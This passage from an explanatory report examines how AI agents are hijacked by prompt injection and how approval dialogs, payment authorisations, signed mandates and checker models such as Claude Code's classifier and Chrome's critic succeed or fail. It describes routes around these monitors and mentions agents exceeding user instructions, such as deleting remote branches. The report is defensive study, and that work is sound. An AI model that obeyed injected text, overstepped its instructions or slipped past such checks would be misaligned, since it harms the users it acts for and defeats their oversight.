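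Both results come from the same trust list. Adding programs to it spares the developer some questions but gives an attacker more tools to misuse, and all 133 silent passes went through a program on the list. Removing programs reduces the silent passes but increases the questions. Weng improved the analysis by adding a few rules, which reduced the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%. In Weng's view, though, a mediator that examines only the commands can't eliminate both problems, and escaping the trade-off would probably require watching what programs do as they run.

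The property also requires that the agent cannot bypass the mediator or reach the display. Weng assumed both conditions but did not implement either. The prototype refused all three attempts to swap an action after approval, which shows that the hash comparison works. But an agent that could bypass the mediator would also avoid the comparison. Weng reports a perfect score on 22 attacks written for the project but tells readers to trust the public catalogue instead. An earlier version had also scored perfectly on its author's own examples but let common abuses through.

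A payment service has a much easier job because a payment order has only a handful of fields with fixed meanings. There is nothing to unwrap, and the supplier file can serve as the trust list. Consent Integrity looks realistic for an assistant whose only powerful tool submits payment orders. If the same assistant can also run arbitrary commands on the office computer, the firm faces Weng's problem in full.

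### A version that works in a browser

Irshad and colleagues built a protected display for agents that operate websites. When the agent is about to submit a form, ordinary software reads the form's real destination, recipient and amount. It shows them to the user in the browser's own frame, which the web page can't alter, and the default answer is "Deny". As the data leave the browser, the software compares the recipient and amount with what the user approved and stops the submission if either has changed.

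The researchers tested this on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, with several language models. The table gives the combined results.

| What the user was asked to confirm | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 80% |
| The page's own label for the action | 72% | 77% |
| The true action, in the browser's frame | 0% | 78% |

The ordinary dialog stopped hardly any attacks, which supports the case against letting the attacker's text describe the action. The zero needs more caution because the "user" was a script that, when given the true action, refused everything the software had marked as high-risk. The result therefore shows that the software warned correctly about every attack the agents attempted, and that someone who obeyed every warning would have been safe.

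The warnings also depended on how specific the user's request was. The software marked an action as high-risk if it involved an outside recipient or an amount that the user had not mentioned. In the legitimate tasks, the user's instruction included every outside recipient and amount. The invoice owner says only "pay this month's invoices", so every payment would carry a warning under this rule. She would soon learn to ignore the warnings unless the firm replaced the rule with a check against the supplier file.

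### Three signatures and one screen

A firm can require approval from several people instead of relying on one. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit did this, but thieves still took about 1.5 billion dollars from it on 21 February 2025. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. No AI agent was involved, but the approval process failed in the way Weng describes.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after at least three people had signed (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025). The signers all viewed and signed transactions through the same outside service, Safe{Wallet}, and the thieves had altered its interface. In an interim report, the security firm Sygnia traced the attack to a Safe developer's computer, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

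The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said that he had confirmed the web address was Safe's real one and that all the signers had seen the correct destination on the screen. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that they had actually signed a transaction that replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the thieves controlled. Trail of Bits also blames blind signing, in which a person signs transaction data without a readable version. The signers had no second display that could have shown them the first was wrong.

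Judged by Weng's conditions, the binding worked, because the network executed exactly the data that the signers had signed. But the description on the screen did not come from those data, and the attackers could change what the screen showed. As a result, the signers gave valid signatures to a transaction that none of them had seen.

Requiring three signatures is a good defence against a thief who has stolen one person's key or bribed one employee, but it adds very little against a thief who controls the screen that all the signers use. The falsified screen that Bybit's signers saw showed no sign of fraud, so a fourth or tenth signer would have had no more reason to refuse than the first. An extra signer would have helped only by reading the transaction another way, such as on a separate device that decoded it.

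The same applies to a firm that has two managers approve each payment in one app. If the assistant can write what the app displays, the second manager protects the firm from a dishonest first manager but not from the assistant.

### How often people notice

Weng explicitly leaves open whether a person understands an accurate description. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about actions an agent proposed. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set.

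In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A note with injected instructions leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. Even an accurate display of this action would look fine, because the problem arose several steps earlier, when the agent made the file.

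Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The last column of the table, calculated with Bayes' rule, gives the risk that remains after an approval if 5% of requests are harmful, as in the earlier example of changed bank details.

| What the interface showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Risk after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 3.1% |
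| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 2.5% |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.9% |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.5% |

The exact details in the second row are roughly what Weng's mediator would display, and people who saw them still approved more than 40% of harmful requests. The next improvement came from showing what the user had originally allowed and what the agent had done so far. The fourth interface used the same facts to state that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The person still had to compare this with the restriction.

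Hossain and colleagues are cautious about claiming that the fourth interface improves on the log. After statistical adjustment, it led to 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Where the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the two interfaces did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each. The participants were unpaid volunteers, 20 per interface, and half the requests they saw were harmful. The owner of a small firm might see one a year and would probably be less watchful.

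Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users had approved 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful person would have approved them too.

The company therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's classifier, an automated check that judges each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same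 commands, or 89%.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only about 5% of those it missed (6 of 116), perhaps because the missed commands had fewer obvious signs of danger. With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive. Adding such a reviewer to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

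Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer the result, because customers who answer fewer prompts get more work done. The testers weren't risking their own code, which may have made them careless. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Weng cites an independent stress test by Ji and colleagues in which the classifier missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially where the limits of the task were unclear. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

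Still, these objections mostly concern the classifier's 89%. The testers' 13.6% is harder to dismiss, because no attacker had falsified the dialog and it showed the dangerous command in plain text.

If the owner reviewed payments as these testers reviewed commands, refusing 13.6% of the fraudulent ones and approving 97% of the genuine ones, her approval would reduce the risk of fraud from 5% to 4.5%. The call to the number on file reduced it to about 0.05%. The comparison is rough, because payments aren't commands and an owner cares about her own money. But she would have to review payments far more carefully than the testers reviewed commands for her approval to reduce the risk as much as the call did.

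### Approval fatigue

People who face the same question hundreds of times stop reading it, which security researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that the burden of reviewing an agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had given them too little information, for example by showing a command that runs a script without showing what the script does. Such a prompt is accurate but gives the user no basis for a decision. A May 2026 review, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in commercial products are like this, showing only a bare command on a single line.

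According to Anthropic's usage data, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped reviewing actions when they were in a hurry. A product that widens an agent's permissions based on these clicks may be responding to users' fatigue rather than their wishes.

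People who are careful in general still seem to approve some actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than others, perhaps because they use agents more. The answers are self-reported, and people rarely exaggerate how careless they are, so the 61% could be an underestimate.

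One response is to ask for approval of larger units of work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more closely, or plans may need correcting more often, since a user can reject one because he prefers another approach. Anthropic's figures can't separate the two explanations. Approving a plan also ties the approval less tightly to the actions that will run. If the owner approves "pay this month's invoices" as a plan, she has approved no account number, so the payment service still has to take the numbers from the supplier file.

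The firm would do better to ask the owner less often and make each question easier to answer. Suppose it pays 60 invoices a month, and its suppliers change banks six times a year between them. She gets 720 questions a year if the payment service asks about every payment, but only six if it asks just about new accounts and pays those already in the supplier file without asking, up to the amount on the order. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how 303 people coped with deception through an AI agent, recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort. The service could do both by holding the payment, showing the old account next to the new one, and displaying the supplier's phone number from the file.

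An independent display ensures that the owner can see the thief's account number, but she may approve the payment without reading it. The six questions should therefore not end in a yes button that she can click out of habit. The service could instead require her to enter the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the new account. She can answer honestly only if she has made the call, and making up a name would be a deliberate lie rather than a lapse of attention.

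## Approval on a second device and signed authorisations

The owner's six questions a year could appear on her phone instead of the office computer where the assistant runs. The phone adds protection if the assistant can't read or write the messages between it and the bank, but not if it only displays text the assistant supplied or if her answer returns through a page the attacker controls.

### One-time codes

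Many services send a one-time code and ask the user to type it into the login page. If the code went to the accounts mailbox, the assistant could read it. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* (SP 800-63B-4), part of the US standards agency's current identity guidelines, prohibits services from using email for out-of-band authentication.

NIST calls a device out-of-band when it communicates with the service over a separate channel. An app on the same phone or computer can qualify as out-of-band, provided the device doesn't leak information from one channel to the other without the user's participation. An assistant that can read the owner's notifications breaks that condition. If the owner's text messages also appear on the office computer, a texted code may be no safer than an emailed one.

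Even when the assistant can't read the phone, an attacker can obtain the code through a false login page:

1. The owner follows a link to a copy of the bank's website and enters her password.
2. The attacker's software immediately enters the same password at the real bank.
3. The real bank texts her a code.
4. She types the code into the false page, and the attacker's software passes it to the bank, which lets him in.

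The text message was genuine and reached the right person, but she passed the code to the attacker. NIST doesn't consider any code that a person types to be phishing-resistant, because typing it doesn't tie it to a particular session. NIST also requires out-of-band codes to expire within ten minutes and work only once, but relaying one takes seconds.

Some services instead show a number on both devices and ask the user to press "approve" if the numbers match. NIST no longer accepts this method, because people approve without comparing. Attackers have exploited this by sending repeated requests until somebody approves one to stop the interruptions. NIST now requires the user to transfer the secret from one device to the other, for instance by typing it or scanning a barcode. Picking the right number from a short list isn't enough, since the user might guess it.

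### What a passkey proves

A passkey replaces the code with a pair of keys. The owner's phone or a small security key holds the private key, and the bank holds the matching public key. When she logs in, the bank sends a random number and her device signs it. The browser lets the device use only the key that belongs to the domain name it is connected to. On a copy of the bank's website, the browser finds no matching key, so she has nothing to hand over even if she hasn't noticed the false address.

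This meets NIST's definition of phishing resistance, which requires protection "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". NIST considers it even safer to tie the login to the individual encrypted connection, because that also stops an impostor who has obtained a certificate for the bank's own domain.

But the passkey proves only that the owner logged in at the real bank, so the payment needs its own approval. Without one, an assistant working in the same browser can submit the thief's payment in her session, and the bank will receive it as an order from an authenticated customer.

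### A code for one amount and one payee

EU law requires such an approval for most online payments. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be valid only for those two. Any change to either voids the code. The regulation calls this dynamic linking, and the UK kept an equivalent rule after leaving the EU. Banks can choose their own method. With an app on the owner's phone, the invoice payment could go like this:

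1. *Assistant to bank:* the assistant submits an order for 4,800 pounds to the thief's account.
2. *Bank to phone:* the bank stores the order and sends its amount and payee to the app, with a number it will use only once.
3. *Phone to owner:* the app displays the amount, the payee's name and the account number.
4. *Owner to phone:* she approves with her fingerprint or PIN.
5. *Phone to bank:* the app computes a code and returns it.
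6. *Bank:* the bank checks the code against the outgoing order and sends the money only if it fits.

The code depends on everything that matters:

*code = f(key in the phone, amount, payee, one-time number)*

The linked code does the same job as the hash that the payment service compared before releasing the money. It also makes relaying less useful to the attacker. If a customer types the code into a false page, the attacker can use it only for the payment that her bank described to her.

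However, the thief's account number was in the order from the start, so the bank's record, the phone's display and the code all match. The owner still has to notice that the account is wrong, because the bank doesn't have the firm's supplier file to check it against. UK banks generally compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, which catches a thief who uses an account in his own name but may not catch one who has opened an account in a name very similar to the supplier's.

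The regulation also allows a customer to approve a whole batch of payments at once, using one code that covers the total and the specified payees. If the owner approves 60 invoices this way, the thief's account is one line among 60. A better option for the firm is the regulation's exemption for trusted payees. The bank may skip the approval for payees on a list the customer has created, but must use strong authentication whenever the customer changes the list. The owner would then approve each new account once, after calling the supplier. If she added the thief's account without calling, later payments to it might go out without any approval.

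### Requests that come from software

Dynamic linking covers payments, but an assistant may also need approval to open a file store or connect to a new service, and several specifications set out how software can ask for it. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines CIBA, which sends the request to the user's own device. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has a URL mode that sends the user to a web page outside the agent, and its *Elicitation* (2026) gives the rules for this mode. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed authorisations called mandates, and *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines their current form.

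| Method | Who creates the request | Who displays it | What the signature covers | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic linking | The bank, from the order it received | The bank's app | The amount and the payee | The bank |
| CIBA | The software that wants access | The identity provider, on the user's device | The provider's statement of who logged in | The requesting software, and the service it then uses |
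| MCP's URL mode | The tool's server | The agent's program shows the address, and the browser shows the page | Nothing, unless the page asks for a signature | The tool's server |
| AP2 mandate | The shopping agent | A screen that no language model runs | The purchase, or limits on future purchases | The merchant and the payment companies |

CIBA was designed partly for cases in which the user doesn't control the device making the request, such as a petrol pump or a bank teller's computer. An assistant that reads strangers' emails fits that description. Its software sends a request to the identity provider, the company that manages the user's login, and the provider contacts her phone. Once she approves, the provider issues the software an access token, a digital pass for the service, without her password going through the assistant.

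The weak point is an optional "binding message", a short text that both devices display so the user can tell they are handling the same transaction. The requesting software writes it. If the firm lets the assistant compose the message, the attacker's email can influence what appears on the owner's phone, and "Usual supplier, monthly invoice" will look as convincing there as on the office computer. ConnectID (2026), a CIBA profile for an Australian identity service, makes the message mandatory and requires a readable statement of purpose, but the text still comes from the party requesting the user's approval.

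Comparing the message on two screens and pressing "approve" also resembles the method NIST has dropped. CIBA lets the identity provider choose a stronger login method. CIBA also has an optional user code, a secret the software must include before the provider will send a request to the phone. The code can stop an attacker from flooding her with requests, as long as the assistant doesn't store it.

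### A page outside the agent

In MCP's ordinary form mode, the user's answers pass through the client, the program that runs the agent. MCP forbids servers from requesting passwords, access keys or payment credentials this way. In URL mode, the server supplies a web address instead. The client must show the full address and get the user's consent, then open the page so that neither the client nor the model can inspect it or see what the user types. On an iPhone, for example, the client may use an Apple browser component that keeps the page separate from the app, but not one that lets the app inspect the page.

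The client's "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. The server checks for itself whether she finished there, so a hijacked agent gains nothing by claiming that she approved. But MCP bans form mode for secrets, and a plain yes to a payment isn't a secret, so the payment service could still ask for it through a form. The answer would then come from the agent's own program. The firm should therefore insist on URL mode for approvals as well.

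The server must also check who opened the page. In an example from the specification, Alice starts connecting an outside account, receives a web address, and tricks Bob into opening it. Bob logs in and approves, thinking he is connecting his own account, and a server that doesn't check who he is gives Alice access to Bob's account. To prevent this, the server can check that the user logged in on Bob's browser is the one whose agent started the request.

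Since the July 2026 revision, servers may send such requests only while handling one from the client. An attacker who steers an agent can still make it start a request that the user never wanted. Descope's *July 2026 MCP revision*, a login-software vendor's account of the changes, therefore overstates the protection when it argues that every prompt now traces back to something the user started.

Developers are already adopting URL mode. MCP C# SDK's *Elicitation* lists payments among its uses, and a second standard adopted it in July, according to Agent Client Protocol's *Elicitation stabilized* (2026). URL mode doesn't protect an owner whose assistant can operate her browser, since the assistant could open the page and click the button. To prevent this, the page should ask for a passkey on a device that requires her fingerprint or a press of a physical button.

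The agent's own keys need similar separation. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an unfinished draft by engineers from companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, proposes that the language model must never have access to credentials, because a prompt injection could make it disclose or misuse them. Keeping a key away from the model stops the attacker from stealing it, but the software around the model will still use the key for any action the model requests, unless a separate check blocks it.

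### How a signed mandate works

AP2 treats any participant as a potential attacker if a language model handles its communication. A single purchase with the user present goes through these steps:

1. The shopping agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate, which covers what the user is buying, and a payment mandate, which covers who receives how much and from which card or account.
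3. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code, displays both mandates. The user authenticates and consents, and the surface signs them.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, verifies the payment mandate and issues a token for the purchase.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it created and starts the payment. Its payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this checkout.

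Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so a hijacked agent can't get approval for one cart and pay for another. In Consent Integrity's terms, AP2 provides for binding and, if the trusted surface is well built, a protected display.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows one company to provide both the shopping agent and the trusted surface. In one variant, that company also signs mandates with its own key instead of the user's, so anyone relying on a "user-signed" mandate should check whose key signed it. The merchant then depends on the company to keep the agent away from both the screen and the key.

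A merchant's signature doesn't show that the merchant is honest either. If an injection sends the agent to a fraudulent shop, the shop can sign its own checkout and every hash will match. A signature would help with the invoice if the firm already had the supplier's public key, since a thief who controlled only the supplier's mailbox couldn't sign a new bill.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and American Express, as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported. The design lets card networks verify the payment mandate themselves and issue a token restricted to one purchase. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, where one working group on agent authentication and another on payments are developing it further.

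Support for AP2 at its launch doesn't show that shops and shoppers are using it. The documentation for version 0.2 is also inconsistent: it defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents but gives "100.50" as an example. A program that confused dollars with cents would enforce a limit 100 times too high or too low. The first version is designed mainly for cards, with real-time bank transfers planned for later, so the firm could not yet rely on it for most supplier invoices.

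### Mandates for purchases made while the user is away

AP2 also lets a user sign a mandate in advance and leave. This *open* mandate contains limits instead of a finished purchase. The limits can include which merchants the agent may pay, the maximum per payment, a total budget, how often it may pay and until when. The mandate also contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds a purchase that fits, it signs the final mandates with the matching private key, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the limits.

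| | Approval of one purchase | Mandate given in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | The final items, price and payee | The limits |
| Who approves the final purchase | The user | The agent, with its own key |
| When an attacker can interfere | Before the user approves | Before she signs, and at any time until the mandate expires |
| Most an attacker can take | The payment she approved | Everything the limits allow |

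Suppose the owner is going on holiday for two weeks and asks the assistant to draft a mandate for the invoices due while she is away. The assistant has already read the thief's email, so it lists the supplier with the thief's account. She recognises the supplier's name and signs. Every later check will pass, because she has authorised that account. Her signature may also count against her in a dispute, since AP2 mandates are meant to serve as evidence of what the user agreed to.

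The limits determine how much this mistake can cost:

*maximum loss = min(total budget, number of payments × limit per payment)*

If she allows ten payments of up to 5,000 pounds each and a total of 20,000 pounds, the thief can take at most 20,000 pounds, compared with the 4,800 he would have got if she had approved only the single invoice.

The list of payees matters more than the amounts. If it contained only accounts that were in the supplier file before the email arrived, the thief would get nothing, even if he controlled the assistant for the whole fortnight. He could still make the assistant pay a genuine supplier twice, but the firm would have a good chance of recovering that money.

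Time limits are harder to set. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that allows the agent to finish its task, and the open mandates in its documentation last one hour. But it also describes tasks such as buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below 100 dollars, which could take weeks. During that time, a web page or an email could steer the agent towards a bad purchase within the mandate's limits.

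Some of AP2's safeguards fail if the agent is hijacked or the merchant is fraudulent. To prevent several purchases under one mandate, AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. A hijacked agent can ignore this rule, so the credential provider should keep its own count, as it must anyway to enforce a budget. A merchant that is unsure whether a purchase fits the request can ask the user to approve it, but a fraudulent merchant has no reason to do so. The credential provider can also ask the user, and is a better choice because it gains nothing from the sale.

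The mandate is least protected while it is being drafted. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it believes the user wants, but a manipulated agent can give a reassuring summary of a bad mandate. AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants, and Kasselman and colleagues leave open how software should turn a task into requests for access.

The firm can close much of this gap by not letting the assistant draft the mandate. The payment service can fill in the payees from the supplier file, and the owner can type the amounts and end date herself. If the assistant proposes an additional account, the service should leave it out of the mandate and hold any payment to it until the owner returns and calls the supplier.

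## Checkers that judge an action without reading the attacker's text

The owner can't review everything her assistant does, and a malicious email can deceive a guard model that reads it, so engineers have built checkers that never receive the email. The checker is a second model that gets the owner's request and the assistant's proposed action, and decides whether the action serves the request. An attacker may still hijack the assistant, but he can no longer influence the checker in the easiest way, by putting text for it in the email.

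*PlanGuard* (2026) describes a simple checker. A planning model receives only the user's instruction and the list of tools, and writes a plan of the tool calls the task should need. If the agent calls a tool that isn't in the plan, ordinary code blocks it. If the agent calls a planned tool with values that differ from the plan, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless. But that model also receives the reasoning the agent wrote just before the call. The agent may have written it after reading the attacker's text, so a hijacked agent can use this reasoning to justify its own action.

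### What Claude Code's classifier receives

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, as Willison reported in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, the classifier that Anthropic later compared with human testers answers most of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. The classifier is a general language model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a long set of instructions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's own explanations, which the software removes.

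The software removes tool results because an attacker's text usually enters through them. Suppose the agent opens a file telling it to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never receives that instruction, but it can still compare the action with the user's request and find that nothing in the request authorises it.

An agent could also mislead a classifier that reads its explanations, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion or that the files were definitely the agent's own.

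Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs on actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. The classifier did worse when it also received the explanations and tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for agents that are too eager or that misjudge what an action will affect. In one internal incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a remote server. The classifier can block a hijacked agent's action for the same reasons, but its published error rates are a better guide to how well it handles overeager agents than hijacked ones.

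A separate probe scans tool results for injections and adds a warning before the agent reads them. Like the filters in the earlier tests, it reads the same text as the agent. Anthropic argues that the two layers reinforce each other, because an attacker has to get past the probe and then steer the agent into an action that seems safe and wanted when judged by a classifier that hasn't read the attacker's text.

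### The order of decisions

Many actions never reach the classifier. Apart from some exceptions, the engineering post and Anthropic's current documentation give this order:

1. *Fixed rules.* Ordinary code compares the action with lists of what to allow, what to refuse and what to ask the user about. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs.
2. *Reading and editing.* Read-only actions and edits in the project folder go ahead, except for edits to certain protected files. Anthropic reasons that developers can review such edits through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
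3. *First stage of the classifier.* Everything else goes to the model, including shell commands and web requests. It gives a one-word answer, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
4. *Second stage.* If the first answer is to block, the model receives the same record again and reasons about the case before it decides.

The classifier's rules also have an order of precedence, set out in Anthropic's configuration guide. Some prohibitions, such as the one on sending company data outside the company, apply whatever the user wants. Others don't apply if the action falls under a listed exception or the user has described that exact action in a message. For example, a user can authorise a forced push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, by writing "force-push this branch" but not by writing "clean up the repo".

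After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route and not work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't end a long task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The two documents differ on what happens when nobody is there to ask. According to the engineering post, the software ends the run. Under the current documentation, the software blocks the refused action but the agent keeps working. A hijacked agent could then keep trying variations of the action, so a firm that runs agents unattended should set its own limit on refused attempts.

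### False alarms and misses

Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

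The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 harmless actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

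At these rates, if 5% of proposed actions were dangerous, about 0.9% of approved actions would be dangerous. That is lower than the 4.5% with reviewers like Anthropic's human testers, but still about 17 times the risk after the call to the number on file. The comparison with payments is rough.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a forced push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Weng cites, stress-tested auto mode with ambiguous requests and found that it let most unauthorised actions through, partly because edits in the project folder skip the classifier.

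To test auto mode against injections, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models had succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without added safeguards, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The researchers had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a few weeks later, a researcher named Rehberger reported attacks that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in a small number of runs.

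### Chrome's critic and its site limits

A browser agent has to read web pages, including reviews and adverts written by strangers. In January 2026, Google launched auto browse, which lets its Gemini model open websites and click around for the user (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). The month before, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the planned safeguards and introduced the User Alignment Critic.

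A planning model reads the pages and proposes each step. A separate critic model, also built with Gemini, then checks the step against the user's goal and approves or rejects it. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered web content. If it rejects the step, the planner gets feedback and tries again. If the planner keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

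Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the planner but argues that it also has a simpler job. Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) describes the same restriction. Neither source gives error rates for the critic, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's classifier.

Google also limits which sites the agent can use. Browsers normally keep websites apart so that a malicious page can't read the user's bank account in another tab, but an agent that works in several tabs could carry data from one site to another. Google's design therefore gives each task two sets of origins (an origin is roughly one website). The agent may only read pages from the first set, but may read and act on pages from the second. If a page includes an advert from a site in neither set, the model never receives the advert.

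A gating function that isn't exposed to web content decides which sites are relevant to the task, and the planner can't add a site without the function's approval. Ordinary code also checks any web address the model writes and allows only known, public ones. Without this check, a hijacked agent could leak private data by putting it into an address and opening that address.

The first release was simpler and tracked only the sites the agent could act on. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven AI browsers early in 2026. They found that Chrome with Gemini was among those where a successful injection could potentially steal data from another site, though they didn't demonstrate a full attack on Chrome.

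If the invoice assistant worked in Chrome, the site limits could prevent it from copying the firm's bank balance to a stranger's website. They wouldn't stop the invoice thief, because the task requires access to both the mailbox and the bank. Chrome requires the user to confirm before the agent opens a banking site, which it identifies from a fixed list of sensitive sites. The agent is also supposed to pause for confirmation before a payment, but both confirmations rely on the owner to notice that something is wrong.

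### How the attacker's words can still reach the checker

An attacker's text can reach the checker inside the action. A tool call may contain a whole email, a web address or a program, and the agent may have copied any of these from something the attacker wrote. Claude Code's classifier has to read some of this text because Anthropic wants it to judge the script an agent runs as well as the harmless-looking command that starts it. Parker claims only that web content can't poison Chrome's critic "directly".

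The firm can narrow this route by limiting what the checker receives. If the payment service sends it only the supplier's entry in the file, an account number, and an amount, the attacker can influence the checker only through the eight digits of the account number. If the service also sends the payment reference, he can get the assistant to write "change confirmed by phone" there.

Delegation gives attackers a less obvious route. When one agent hands part of its task to another, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so whatever the second agent does may look authorised. Claude Code's classifier therefore reviews the task before the handoff and the second agent's work afterwards. If the work looks suspicious, the first agent still receives it, but with a warning attached.

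The agent and the classifier also share project instructions. Many coding projects keep conventions for the agent in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's classifier reads too. This is useful because a rule such as "never force push" guides both models. But anyone who can change the file, including an outside contributor whose edit a busy developer accepts, can give instructions to both models at once.

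Anthropic's classifier ignores any of its own rule settings that it finds in the project folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise set its own permissions. A firm should review changes to CLAUDE.md as carefully as changes to the classifier's rules.

The checker may also share a model with the agent. Claude Code's classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and can fall back to the session's model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. Sharing a model matters less here than for a guard that reads the email, because a phrase that hijacks the agent can't hijack a checker that never receives it. But if a model tends to interpret "clean up" as permission to delete, the agent and the checker may both make that mistake. Using another developer's model helps only partly, since models from different companies also share errors.

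Anthropic's description of the restricted view covers requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the actions instead, and customers should ask whether that review leaves out the same text.

### What the checker cannot know

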